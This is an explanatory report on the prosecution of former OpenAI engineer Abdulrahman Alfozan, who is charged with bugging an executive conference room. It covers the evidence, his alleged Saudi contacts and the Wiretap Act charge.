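# The recorded OpenAI meetings disclosed by prosecutors in the Alfozan case, November 2026

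## Who is Abdulrahman Alfozan, and what is he charged with?

Abdulrahman Alfozan is a Saudi engineer who worked at OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, from July 2025 until October 2026. US federal prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder in a conference room that the company's executives use. FBI agents arrested him on 9 October 2026. In November, prosecutors also alleged in court that his laptop held recordings of many OpenAI meetings, including at least one with representatives of a foreign government. He has pleaded not guilty and has not been tried.

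Almost everything public about the first weeks of the case comes from the prosecution. The main document is the complaint, which sets out the charges and is supported by an FBI agent's sworn written statement (affidavit). The court unsealed the complaint on 13 October. *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), a Department of Justice press release, summarised it the same day, and reporters then quoted the affidavit at greater length.

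### His career and his access

Alfozan is 35. He became a permanent resident of the United States in 2020, according to New York Times reporting quoted in Slashdot's *More Details on Arrested Saudi OpenAI Employee* (2026). Accounts of his career usually rely on his own LinkedIn profile. *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?* (Kanchwala, 2026) draws on it to report that he studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of California, Berkeley. Before OpenAI he was a senior systems engineer at Meta and a founding engineer at Nash, a start-up that makes AI software for logistics.

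Alfozan's LinkedIn title at OpenAI was "engineering lead", while the Justice Department calls him an engineer. ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026) reported that OpenAI placed him on its product team. Product teams at AI companies ordinarily build the applications that customers use, while other teams train the underlying models.

Alfozan's job gave him access to the building and to an internal AI assistant that he could ask about offices, meeting rooms and calendars. Prosecutors say he had no authority to enter the executive conference room or take part in meetings there. Only executives and their assistants could reserve the room, according to Fortune's Gioino (2026), in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*, which has the fullest account of the affidavit. The FBI agent wrote that OpenAI used the room for internal leadership meetings and for "external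 briefings with government officials and business counterparts". Prosecutors say discussions there often covered unpublished research, product plans and the company's dealings with governments.

OpenAI has said that it has, "at this time", no indications that Alfozan inappropriately accessed or removed model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), source code or customer data. This is somewhat reassuring, but the word "inappropriately" leaves open that he had proper access to some of the source code, as an engineer may well have had. The statement also covers stored files, not the speech that the charge concerns.

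### How OpenAI found the recorder

On or about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into a USB port on the back of the conference room television. It was a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone, wrapped in toilet paper. OpenAI concluded that someone had plugged it in on or about 28 September.

The room had no camera at that point, so there is no footage of anyone installing the recorder. Prosecutors rely instead on cameras elsewhere in the offices. Gioino, citing the affidavit, reports that these placed Alfozan near the room on ten different days in September, including 28 September, when he was there from 2:18 p.m. to 6:30 p.m. The device's software dates from that day. Reports differ on the number of days. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press story drawn from the same complaint,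 gives "a half-dozen occasions", and the Justice Department's release gives only "multiple dates". His four hours near the room on the likely day of installation matter more than the total, though how much his presence proves depends partly on how close to the room he normally worked.

OpenAI said it used its own AI models to work out what the device was and where it came from, and that this led it to an employee. It then went to the FBI.

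In October, it was not known what the recorder had captured, if anything. OpenAI made a forensic copy of the memory card, but the FBI agent wrote that "none of the files on it could be recovered or decrypted". The company and the Justice Department have both described the contents as encrypted, while the agent wrote only that they "may have been". So when prosecutors filed the complaint, they could not cite any conversation that this device had recorded.

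After the discovery, OpenAI put a camera in the room. At about 1:20 p.m. on 5 October, the camera filmed Alfozan coming in and looking behind the television.

According to the Justice Department's chronology, the recorder was installed around 28 September and OpenAI staff found it around 30 September. The company responded by installing a camera, which captured this footage on 5 October. On that timeline, the footage cannot show him planting the recorder, although some reports have described it that way.

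Accounts also differ on what he was doing behind the television. The Justice Department says he "appeared to look" there, ABC News says he was checking the device, and a Fortune photo caption says he was trying to retrieve it. The Justice Department's description is the mildest and the safest to rely on, but it is still damaging. An innocent explanation would have to account for why, as prosecutors allege, he entered a room he had no right to be in and appeared to look in the one spot where someone had hidden a recorder.

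Prosecutors say that on the same day Alfozan left a bag unattended in another room, which Gioino identifies as a printer room. Security staff opened the bag and found his wallet, his identification and a second recording board of the same kind, which they removed. Alfozan told the company that he had lost the bag, and he collected it from the lost-and-found around noon the next day. He then wrote to say that a credit card, about $500 in cash, earphones, sunglasses and a power bank were missing.

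The list, as Gioino quotes it, does not mention a circuit board. Prosecutors can argue that Alfozan left it out to avoid drawing attention to it. But if the other items really had gone missing, someone besides the security staff may have been through the bag, which gives the defence some room to argue about how the board got there.

FBI agents arrested Alfozan on Friday 9 October. OpenAI coordinated the timing with investigators and dismissed him the same day. He was due to fly to Saudi Arabia with his family on 12 October.

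### The questions to two AI tools

The complaint also relies on queries to two AI systems, one belonging to OpenAI and one linked to Alfozan's wife.

The first was the internal assistant, which prosecutors say he asked repeatedly before 28 September about building addresses, meeting rooms, room capacities and calendars. He also allegedly asked where "leadership and exec" meetings took place and where outside partners usually met with the company. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which draws on the BBC's reading of the complaint, dates these questions from 17 August to 16 September. Many employees need to know how many people a room holds. Asking where the leadership meets is harder to explain as routine, although an engineer who worked with outside partners might have had a reason to ask about them. The questions are most telling alongside what OpenAI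 later found behind the television.

The second was a chatbot account associated with his wife. According to the complaint, someone used it between 24 and 30 September to ask about making, installing and concealing a recording device. The chatbot's name is not public. Investigators tie the account to Alfozan because it shared identifiers and internet addresses with his own chatbot account and contained references to it. Prosecutors have not charged his wife.

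This may be the strongest evidence in the complaint. Prosecutors say that on 27 and 28 September the account sent prompts about the recorder, including a hardware address unique to it. OpenAI staff did not find the recorder until 30 September. If prosecutors have the dates and the address right, whoever typed those prompts had handled the recorder, or had information from someone who had, before OpenAI knew it existed. Alfozan's use of both accounts would explain the shared identifiers and internet addresses, but two people who live together can also share a connection and a computer. Identifying Alfozan as the person who typed the prompts therefore relies on the office cameras and the bag.

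### One charge, and the first hearings

A criminal complaint is the usual way to open a federal case quickly. An investigator, often an FBI agent, swears to a written account of the facts, and a judge decides whether it shows probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed a crime. In an unrelated case in the same court six months earlier, FBI Special Agent Villalobos (2026) set out the evidence under oath in *Affidavit in Support of Application for a Criminal Complaint and Arrest Warrant*, and the papers went to a judge by telephone. A complaint is best read as one side's opening account, because the defence has no part in this step and probable cause is a far lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a conviction.

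The complaint charges Alfozan with one count of using, or "endeavoring to use", a device to intercept oral communications, under the federal Wiretap Act (section 2511(1)(b) of Title 18 of the US Code). Interception means using a device to acquire the contents of a communication, and the word "endeavoring" extends the offence to attempts. That wording was useful to prosecutors, who had a memory card that nobody could read. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, a $250,000 fine and three years of supervised release, a period of court-ordered monitoring after prison.

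Officials described the case in broader terms than the charge. "For us it is a matter of national security," said Craig Missakian, the US Attorney for the Northern District of California, whose national security section is prosecuting. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, spoke of protecting American intellectual property from foreign threats. Yet Alfozan is not charged with stealing trade secrets or acting as an agent of a foreign government. The complaint gives no detail of what he might have wanted to do with any recordings, the Associated Press noted, and the Justice Department's release of 13 October did not allege that any government was involved. Prosecutors raised his Saudi contacts five days later, in a detention memo asking the court to hold him before trial. In it, they also warned that he could face "additional serious charges", according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee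 arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026).

His lawyer at the time, William Pernik, called the allegations "wholly out of character" and asked the public to withhold judgment. He promised to investigate "who was responsible", which leaves open the argument that someone else planted the recorder. Pernik also said that the arrest was a surprise and that Alfozan was "proud" to work at OpenAI, according to Forlini (2026), in *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*.

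Alfozan entered no plea at his first court appearance on 13 October. This is normal in a federal felony case, where the defendant pleads later, at an arraignment, once prosecutors have a formal charge, usually a grand jury indictment. Alfozan pleaded not guilty to the one count on Friday 6 November through a new lawyer, David Rizk. *OpenAI会议室窃听案*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), reported the hearing, relaying the Wall Street Journal's account.

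Magistrate judges held these early hearings. They are appointed for fixed terms by the district judges of a federal court, and they handle the first stages of criminal cases, such as warrants, first appearances and bail. A district judge presides over a felony trial and can overturn a magistrate judge's decision to release or detain a defendant. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) calls Alex Tse, who ruled on bail in October, a district judge. He is a magistrate judge, so a district judge in the same court could review his ruling.

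On 19 October 2026, Tse ordered Alfozan held without bail, finding a "significant" risk that he would fail to appear in court. Tse made the decision at a detention hearing, where a judge determines whether a defendant must wait for trial in jail but does not decide guilt. The judge considers whether any set of conditions, such as an ankle monitor or the surrender of a passport, would reasonably ensure that the defendant returns to court and that the public stays safe.

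## What do prosecutors say was on the laptop?

Prosecutors say Alfozan's personal computer held hundreds of audio files, including recordings of dozens of OpenAI meetings. In October, their only audio evidence was a memory card that nobody could read. They described the files in a court filing on Monday 23 November 2026 (the "November opposition"), which opposed a request by Alfozan's new lawyer, David Rizk, for his release. Alfozan had been in custody for more than five weeks when Rizk made the request.

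The New York Times and Bloomberg reported on the filing the same day. The Indian newspaper Jagran (2026) relayed the Times's account in Hindi. Techkoll's *Åklagare* (2026), a Swedish summary that an AI system wrote and an editor reviews, drew on both American reports. So these details are second-hand, and they come from a document prosecutors wrote to keep Alfozan in jail. A judge deciding on bail does not apply the rules of evidence that govern a trial, so prosecutors could describe the recordings without playing them. Still, they gave dates, a room and a folder count, all of which the defence can check.

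### Hundreds of files, dozens of meetings

The audio files were in folders arranged by date, according to Jagran. Fifteen folders covered 8 to 28 September and included recordings of meetings in the executive conference room on 12 days.

The laptop could have held hundreds of files from only dozens of meetings. A long meeting can take up several files, and a recorder that starts when someone speaks and stops when the room goes quiet would split one meeting into many files. Some files may also contain an empty room or conversations unrelated to OpenAI. Borja's (2026) headline, *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*, uses the larger number. It is a fair count of the files, but a reader could easily mistake it for the number of meetings.

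The dates suggest that the recording was routine. The period from Tuesday 8 September 2026, the day after Labor Day, to Monday 28 September contains exactly 15 working days. If each folder holds one day's audio, there is a folder for every one of them. Someone who only occasionally recorded a meeting to help with his notes would be unlikely to have recordings from every working day for three weeks.

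The Financial Times reported a total of more than 160 hours of audio. That figure may come from the November opposition or from the motion to revoke Alfozan's release, which prosecutors filed on 25 November, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. The total may cover all the audio on the computer or only the OpenAI meetings, so dividing it by the number of meetings would not give a reliable average length.

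The 160 hours and the 15 folders may refer to different sets of files, because 160 hours spread over 15 working days would come to more than ten and a half hours a day, longer than most offices are busy. A recorder left running from morning to night could produce that much, as could two recorders in different rooms. In either case, much of the audio would probably be silence or background noise, so the recordings would contain far less than 160 hours of meetings.

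### What the meetings were about

The recordings include meetings about customers, meetings about AI safety and a briefing for a foreign government, according to Techkoll's summary of a New York Times report. At a company like OpenAI, "AI safety" could mean anything from a policy discussion to test results for an unreleased model, and these would differ greatly in value to an outsider.

Prosecutors believe that Alfozan probably captured trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Techkoll, citing Bloomberg, reports that many of the dozens of meetings contained possible trade secrets. Borja's headline is less careful and refers to dozens of recorded discussions of "trade secrets". No court has ruled in this case on whether any particular conversation qualifies.

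The allegation about customers makes OpenAI's October statement about customer data less reassuring than it seemed. The statement may still be correct, but it covered stored files, not what people said about customers in meetings.

Some of the recorded conversations were between OpenAI and its lawyers. Jagran reports that OpenAI has described them as privileged, meaning that it can normally refuse to disclose them because they were confidential and concerned legal advice. A judge could disagree. The description suggests that OpenAI has heard some of the audio or learned enough about it to recognise the conversations. Privileged material also complicates the investigation, because prosecutors normally have a separate group of lawyers, known as a filter team, review it first so that the trial team does not hear privileged conversations.

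### The meeting with a foreign government

At least one recording is of a meeting between OpenAI and representatives of a foreign government. According to Jagran, prosecutors did not name the country. The meeting is probably the same event as the briefing for a foreign government, but the second-hand reports leave some doubt.

In the October detention memo, prosecutors said that OpenAI executives had met government officials in the executive conference room in the days around the recorder's installation, as 凤凰网 reported at the time. Its account does not identify the officials' country, and they may have been American. Such a meeting could at least have happened in that room.

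How serious the recording looks depends on which government the visitors represented. If they were Saudi, Saudi officials would learn little from a recording that their own representatives had not heard, apart from anything OpenAI staff said before the visitors arrived or after they left. If they came from another country, the recording would contain that government's confidential remarks as well as OpenAI's. Prosecutors could have good reasons to withhold the name, such as diplomacy or the continuing investigation. Until the government is named, it would be premature to assume that the meeting has anything to do with Alfozan's alleged Saudi contacts.

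### Did the hidden recorder make these recordings?

Borja wrote that the recordings came from a covert listening device inside one of OpenAI's conference rooms. The dates do not fit with this being the recorder that staff found behind the television.

| Date in 2026 | What prosecutors allege |
|---|---|
| 17 August to 16 September | Alfozan asks OpenAI's internal assistant about rooms, calendars and where leaders meet |
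| 8 September | Date of the first of the 15 folders |
| 24 to 30 September | Someone uses an account linked to his wife to ask about building and hiding a recorder |
| 28 September | Date of the last of the 15 folders, and approximate date of the recorder's installation |
| 30 September | OpenAI staff find the recorder |

The earliest folders date from almost three weeks before the day OpenAI thinks someone plugged in the recorder. Unless OpenAI has the installation date badly wrong, something else made most of the recordings. It could have been a phone, a laptop, or an earlier recorder in the same room, perhaps the second board that security staff found in Alfozan's bag. According to Techkoll, OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had evidence of plans to place more listening devices in the office.

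The prompts to the account linked to his wife show how audio from a device like this could reach a laptop. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes the investigators' list, which includes how to build a "continuous audio recorder" that would save compressed sound files to an SD card (a small removable memory card), how to encrypt the card and, later, how to "decrypt and recover recordings from the removed card". Anyone who followed these steps would have readable copies on a computer. When OpenAI found the recorder on 30 September, it had only the encrypted card.

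The prompts also mention "live listening" through a web browser, which would let someone hear a meeting from elsewhere without retrieving the card. The prompts are requests for help building this feature, so they don't show that it ever worked.

The last folder has the same date as the recorder's software. One explanation is that Alfozan replaced an older recorder with an improved one on 28 September and took the older one's recordings away. The new recorder's audio would then never have reached the laptop, because OpenAI found the device two days later. This fits the dates but is only an inference, and a forensic comparison would be much more reliable. Recording devices often leave traces in their files, such as the format, the background noise and the way the software names each file, which investigators can compare with the two boards.

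The November opposition also appears to identify the AI tool used for the prompts, which prosecutors had not named in October. Jagran reports that Alfozan allegedly used his wife's account on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to prepare the recorder and add voice recognition. If this is the account described in the complaint, OpenAI, which says it was bugged, also holds the records of the prompts. It could have supplied them to investigators quickly, but the defence would have a reason to ask how the company selected and preserved them.

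"Voice recognition" may refer to the "speech-triggered recording" in the list of prompts, where the device switches on when someone talks, or to software that turns speech into text. Transcripts would have made the collection far more useful, because someone could search them for a customer's name in seconds instead of listening to 160 hours of audio.

### Was Alfozan in the meetings?

Prosecutors say Alfozan had recordings made on 12 days in the executive conference room, where he had no authority to be. This implies that he recorded conversations he took no part in, which affects whether the recording was a crime.

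The inference is strong but incomplete, because an executive could have invited an engineer to explain a product, whatever the usual rules about who could attend. One invitation would be unremarkable, but invitations on 12 of 15 working days would be hard to believe for someone who prosecutors say had no business there. Calendar entries, lists of participants and the audio itself, if his voice is on it, should settle most of this.

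Office cameras placed Alfozan near the room on ten days in September, while there are recordings from inside it on twelve days. The gap does not help him much, because a recorder left in the room would have kept working while he was away, and cameras in the surrounding offices could have missed him.

The folders for the other three days are more open to an innocent explanation. If each folder covers one day, these three contain no recordings from the executive conference room, and their audio may come from meetings that Alfozan attended as part of his job. Some of the audio from the 12 days may also come from such meetings, so the total number of recorded meetings is a poor measure of how much he allegedly overheard.

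The laptop also weakens the hint from Alfozan's first lawyer that someone else had planted the recorder. Another person could have plugged a device into a television, but would also have needed a way to put weeks of dated recordings on Alfozan's personal computer. Someone who shared the computer might have done this, but it would have been much harder for a colleague with a grudge.

After the court hearing on 24 November, Rizk welcomed his client's release in a text message to CNBC and said that the defence team looked forward to "defending the case", according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). His comment did not explain the files, which is ordinary caution. A defence lawyer has little to gain from explaining evidence in public before examining it, and Alfozan does not have to prove anything.

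### The photographs and the Dropbox uploads

According to Jagran, prosecutors also allege that on 5 October Alfozan photographed every page of confidential documents about a strategic partnership between OpenAI and another company. Techkoll calls what seem to be the same documents a confidential term sheet, which sets out the main conditions of a deal. Neither outlet names the other company.

A camera filmed him looking behind the television that same day. OpenAI was already investigating, but Alfozan still worked there and could move around the building. If the allegation is true, he continued collecting confidential information after losing the recorder.

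The photographs may be easier to interpret than the audio, because someone who photographs a document page by page has chosen that document and wants all of it, while a microphone picks up whatever people happen to say. The main uncertainty is whether he had permission to see what he photographed. An engineer might need to read partnership terms if his team had to build what the terms promised, but he would then normally have access to the company's copy and little need for photographs.

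Prosecutors say Alfozan also uploaded files to Dropbox, an online storage service (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). It is not clear whether those files were the recordings, the photographs or something else, and many people use Dropbox simply to back up their computers. Uploaded copies remain available after a laptop is seized, and anyone with the password or a sharing link can open them from another country.

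### Did anyone else receive the files?

Prosecutors have not alleged that anyone else heard the recordings. In their November opposition, they said they were still investigating whether Alfozan had shared them, according to Jagran. This is the largest gap in their account, because the national security concerns that officials raised in October depend heavily on someone else having heard the recordings. Keeping them to himself could still be a crime.

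The alleged contents do not identify any one likely recipient. A foreign government might want the briefing and the discussions of AI safety. A competitor or an investor would probably be more interested in customers and the terms of a partnership. Alfozan may also have wanted the material for himself, to help his career or an investment.

Before describing the recordings, prosecutors had acknowledged in court that they had found no evidence of espionage, theft of trade secrets or work as a foreign agent, Jagran reports. Rizk relied on this in his request for release, writing that prosecutors had admitted to finding "no new evidence" for the theory that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets, according to Bot Mutiny. He filed that request the week before the November opposition, so it does not respond to what prosecutors then said about the laptop.

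Prosecutors replied that the defence "appears to presume, without support, that the government's investigation is complete". That is a reasonable point, since the inquiry is less than two months old and there is a large amount of audio to review, but they were also admitting that they could not yet say where the recordings went. The Dropbox account may be the quickest way to find out, since online storage services usually keep records of log-ins and shared links. Those records would not show whether he handed over a copy on a memory card or told someone what he had heard.

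## What contacts with Saudi officials do prosecutors allege?

Prosecutors allege that Alfozan exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him. They also allege that he had contact with the kingdom's communications ministry and its minister and sought details of OpenAI's meetings with Saudi officials. These contacts are the main reason to suspect that he made the recordings for someone else. Prosecutors have not publicly alleged that any of these people asked him to record OpenAI or received anything he recorded.

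The royal family messages appeared in the October detention memo, when the known contact was one unnamed person with a job to offer. In November, prosecutors added the allegations about the ministry and OpenAI's meetings. These were important because they involved officials whose government was in talks with Alfozan's employer.

### The messages about a job in Saudi Arabia

Prosecutors wrote in the memo, quoted by ABC News, that Alfozan was in frequent contact with the royal "throughout 2025 and 2026". If that is literally true, the contact began before OpenAI hired him in July 2025. It continued until at least 5 October 2026, the day a camera filmed him looking behind the conference room television. Their messages from that day could matter more than their messages about jobs, because OpenAI staff had found the recorder five days earlier.

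According to the memo, the royal told Alfozan that an AI initiative was starting in Saudi Arabia and wanted him to join it. In May 2026 the royal wrote, "Saudi needs you more then [sic] the US!" Alfozan replied "100", short for "100 per cent", which prosecutors take to mean that he agreed. That is the usual meaning, but it is also an easy reply to a compliment from a well-connected acquaintance, so it reveals little about what he intended to do.

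Prosecutors say the royal repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan and asked when he planned to leave OpenAI. They say he answered that he would not leave until his stock had vested. Technology companies often pay employees partly in shares that become theirs in stages, and an employee who resigns early usually loses the rest.

This person kept asking when he would leave OpenAI, which helps the defence on the question of spying, because someone with a source inside the company would normally want him to stay there. But a new employer might also want whatever an engineer could bring with him, and a recruiter can ask for information while waiting for him to resign.

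Prosecutors also chose these messages to help persuade a judge to keep Alfozan in jail. They needed evidence that he might leave the country, and messages about moving home provide it. Prosecutors wrote that the two discussed the AI initiative "among other things". The quoted messages may therefore make the whole conversation seem more or less incriminating than it was.

Prosecutors did not identify the royal in the memo or explain how Alfozan knew this person, according to 凤凰网, relaying CNBC. They also did not claim that the royal had told him to install a recorder or take information from OpenAI. One News Page's *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of device plot linked to Saudi royal* (2026) summarised the filings as alleging that Alfozan had "Saudi backing", a much stronger claim than that a Saudi royal had offered him work.

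It also matters whether the royal holds a government post. The Saudi royal family has thousands of members, some of whom run ministries while others run businesses or have no public role. A job offer from a prince who invests in start-ups would be a private matter, even if he described it as a service to the country. The same offer from a minister or security official would be an approach by the state.

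### The communications ministry and its minister

The November allegations leave less doubt about the official status of the contacts, because the alleged contact was with a Saudi government ministry. The Ministry of Communications and Information Technology is the part of the government that deals with foreign technology companies, and its minister, Abdullah Alswaha, has met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at least twice.

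It is not clear how often Alfozan communicated with the minister himself, who started the contact or what they discussed. In the motion to revoke, prosecutors cited "extensive communications with government officials", in KQED's paraphrase. "Extensive" suggests more than a few pleasantries, but it could mean contact with many officials or a long correspondence with one.

In the motion, prosecutors cited these communications to argue that Alfozan's connection to Saudi Arabia would "create an incentive for him to abandon" the United States. That argument concerns whether he would return to court, and it is equally strong if every message was innocent, because an engineer with friends in government and a job waiting in Riyadh has good reasons to go there. The motion is therefore weak evidence that prosecutors think the officials were involved in the recording.

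Prosecutors have described contact between Alfozan and Saudi officials, which many people who do business in the Gulf have also had. The headline of Moon's article goes further and describes him as "allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government", which suggests that he held a position or belonged to an official body.

There is a plausible innocent reason for the contact. Saudi Arabia wants an AI industry and is short of people who have worked at leading AI companies, so the ministry would want to know a Saudi engineer at OpenAI. But the ministry was also dealing with OpenAI, and an employee who is privately in touch with the other side of his company's negotiations has a conflict of interest, even if he never passes on a document. The innocent explanation would be easier to believe if Alfozan told his managers about the contact than if he concealed it.

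### What OpenAI and Saudi Arabia had to discuss

Most of the known discussions concern computing power. Running AI models for millions of users takes large data centres, which need chips, land and a lot of electricity. Saudi Arabia wants to use its energy and money to become a major supplier of computing. In May 2025 it launched Humain, an AI company owned by the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Humain builds data centres and develops its own AI products.

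Alswaha and Altman met in the United States in October 2025, about three months after Alfozan joined OpenAI. The ministry (MCIT) announced the meeting in *Minister of Communications Meets with OpenAI CEO to Strengthen Partnerships in AI* (2025). Their discussion included infrastructure and inference centres, data centres that run trained models to answer users' requests.

They met again during Alswaha's visit to Silicon Valley in September 2026. This time other senior OpenAI executives took part, according to *Communications Minister Strengthens Saudi Arabia’s AI Partnerships, Expands Computing Infrastructure* from SPA, the Saudi state news agency. They discussed working together on advanced AI models and using the computing capacity that Humain is building. Ajel News' *Saudi minister seeks to boost AI partnerships in Silicon Valley*, from about 10 September, adds that one aim was to bring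 AI applications into national use more quickly.

Investment was another possible subject. SPA reported that Alswaha's wider series of meetings on that trip was partly about attracting high-value investment to the kingdom. Saudi investment in OpenAI was also possible, since the technology news site The Information reported in June 2025 that OpenAI had discussed raising money from the kingdom's Public Investment Fund.

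These reports come largely from the Saudi side and describe the meetings in the general terms of official announcements, but they establish that the two sides had something to negotiate. If OpenAI were to rent capacity from Humain, for instance, the two companies would have to agree on the price, the amount of capacity, the length of OpenAI's commitment, and which models OpenAI would make available in the kingdom.

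Prosecutors have not alleged that Saudi negotiators knew OpenAI's position on such questions in advance, but the way negotiations work suggests that this knowledge could be worth a lot of money. A seller who knows the highest price a buyer will pay can ask for almost exactly that. Knowing how urgently OpenAI needed capacity and what it could get elsewhere would also help. OpenAI was already a partner in a large data-centre project in Abu Dhabi, in the neighbouring United Arab Emirates, so Saudi negotiators would have had an obvious interest in the terms of that arrangement.

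The valuable information would be what OpenAI's executives had agreed among themselves to withhold, and a microphone in a room used for leadership meetings could record it.

### The questions about OpenAI's Saudi meetings

The allegation that Alfozan sought details of OpenAI's meetings with Saudi officials may be the most important of the three, because it would connect his contacts in Saudi Arabia with his conduct at work. The royal's job offers alone do not establish that connection.

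How much this adds depends on what Alfozan wanted to know. Saudi officials did not need an informant to tell them when they were meeting OpenAI or who would be in their own delegation. If Alfozan asked only about the date and the guest list, he may have wanted an introduction or an invitation. A Saudi engineer thinking of moving home could reasonably want to meet the minister. Questions about what OpenAI planned to offer, or what executives had said about the Saudis afterwards, would be much harder to explain this way.

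It is not clear whom he asked or whether he got an answer. He may have asked OpenAI's internal assistant, which he had allegedly asked about other meetings. If the Saudi questions were part of the same series, OpenAI should have a record of his exact words and the replies. If he asked a colleague, the evidence would depend on that person's memory unless the question was in writing. If he asked a Saudi official, the messages would show him learning about his employer's meetings from the Saudi side, which would look more like job-hunting than spying.

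Prosecutors could point to the timing. He allegedly questioned the assistant between 17 August and 16 September, and Alswaha's visit fell within that period. The dated folders of audio on his laptop begin on 8 September, about two days before the Ajel News report. This may be a coincidence, since the questions span a month and 8 September was also the first working day after a public holiday.

One recording captures a meeting with a foreign government that prosecutors have not named. It could be Saudi Arabia, because the minister visited while the recordings were being made. But Alswaha may have met Altman somewhere other than the executive conference room, and OpenAI meets officials from many countries. The government meetings that prosecutors mentioned in October were probably not part of this visit, since they took place around 28 September, more than two weeks after it.

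### Raed Ventures and Echelon

Alfozan also had a business connection to Saudi Arabia that he did not hide. On 8 February 2025 the Saudi venture-capital firm Raed Ventures announced him as one of about 20 venture partners, according to a Fortune report relayed in 凤凰网's *揭秘被FBI逮捕的OpenAI员工* (2026). A venture partner usually works part-time, finding start-ups for the firm to invest in and advising them, often for a share of any profits. He took the role about five months before OpenAI hired him, so his job there was not the reason he got it.

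When Fortune published its report in October 2026, Raed's website still showed his photograph, and the firm had not answered a question about whether he was still connected with it. OpenAI did not say whether it allowed him to hold an outside investment role, and did not provide its conflict-of-interest policy. Outside investment roles are common among engineers in Silicon Valley, but an investor who works at OpenAI can learn which products the company is about to launch and could infer from that which start-ups are about to prosper or fail.

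The connection also shows that Alfozan had ordinary ways to meet wealthy and well-connected Saudis. Prince Khalid bin Bader Al Saud joined Raed as a venture partner in 2025, ifeng (凤凰网) reported. Prosecutors did not name the prince in the October detention memo, and they did not link the royal in the messages to Raed. The shared affiliation is not enough to identify the prince as that royal.

The same firm, Raed, is an investor in Echelon, which the prince founded in Riyadh in 2025, according to Wamda's *Saudi AI startup Echelon secures backing from East40, RAED Ventures and Avra* (2026). Some reports call the company Echelon AI. It helps Saudi companies and government bodies choose foreign AI technology, adapt it to local needs and use it, but does not sell an AI product of its own. In October 2026 it was planning a new arm to place engineers inside its customers' organisations and an institute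 to train Saudi engineers.

Echelon would have had use for an engineer with Alfozan's experience, and it was starting up at the time of the WhatsApp messages, so it could be the "initiative" the royal described. Humain could be too, since it was also new in 2025 and needed engineers, and Saudi Arabia has had many other AI projects in the past two years. Wamda's article about the funding does not mention Alfozan. The link between him and Echelon is a shared connection with one investment firm, which is too little to show that he worked for the company, invested in it or planned to join it.

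### Was he working for a government or planning to go home?

The job offers, the investment role and the contact with the ministry are all consistent with people in his home country courting an expatriate engineer. So is a note headed "Riyadh tasks". ABC News reports that investigators found the note, which was last edited on 13 September and allegedly listed finding an apartment, finding a job for his wife and getting a Saudi passport for his son.

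The note seems to conflict with his answer about the stock, because he had said he would stay until it vested but was preparing to move. His parental leave may explain this. He was due to start it in Saudi Arabia in October, and employees on leave keep their jobs and often continue to vest shares, so he could have tried living in Riyadh without giving up either.

However, none of this explains the recordings, since he would not need hundreds of audio files from his employer's meetings to accept a job offer. If the allegations about the laptop are true, the defence will have to give a reason for the files unrelated to his contacts, or show that someone else made them.

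The suspicion that he was gathering information for a government offers a reason, and the alleged questions about Saudi meetings support it, but there is no sign of an arrangement. Prosecutors did allege one in an earlier Saudi case involving Twitter, another San Francisco technology company. In 2019 a grand jury indicted former Twitter employees Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah for acting as unregistered agents of Saudi Arabia. They were accused of looking up private information about users, including critics of the Saudi government, and giving it to Saudi officials, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. Prosecutors also charged Abouammo with giving the FBI false documents about payments from a Saudi official. In the Alfozan case, prosecutors have not publicly alleged that information reached a government or that an official paid Alfozan.

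Alfozan could also have collected the material on his own initiative, to make himself more valuable to a future employer or to start a business in Saudi Arabia. That would fit the planned move, the interest in Saudi meetings and the alleged photographs of a partnership agreement. On the public evidence, this explains more of the allegations than either a simple job search or an assignment from a government. But it is a guess about motive, and a single message asking him for a recording would disprove it.

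The defence has given no detailed public account of the contacts. Before prosecutors disclosed the messages, Alfozan's first lawyer said he "came to the US with a dream" (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect 'came to the US with a dream'*). That description seems at odds with his apparent agreement that Saudi Arabia needed him more, although many immigrants feel loyal to two countries. ABC News reported that the first lawyer's firm declined to comment on the October detention memo. Rizk, his current lawyer, has focused on the lack of evidence for espionage or theft.

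Prosecutors say the Saudi government has helped Alfozan's family travel and offered money for his bail. Governments often help citizens arrested abroad, so this assistance does not show that Saudi officials knew about the recorder. The Saudi government did not immediately respond to requests for comment in October, according to One News Page.

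## What would prosecutors have to prove, and is it more than secret recording?

To convict Alfozan of the one offence he faces, prosecutors have to prove that he deliberately used a device to record other people's private speech, or tried to. They do not have to prove that he stole a trade secret, worked for Saudi Arabia or played a recording to anyone else. Of the more serious charges that officials have hinted at, what they have disclosed best supports theft of trade secrets. For economic espionage or acting as a foreign agent, prosecutors would need evidence of a purpose or an agreement that they have not described.

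### The elements of the recording charge

Congress passed the Wiretap Act in 1968 to deal with hidden microphones as well as tapped telephones. The wording of Alfozan's charge comes from section 2511(1)(b) of the U.S. Code's *Interception and Disclosure of Wire, Oral or Electronic Communications Prohibited*. That subsection covers anyone who intentionally "uses" or "endeavors to use" a device to intercept an oral communication.

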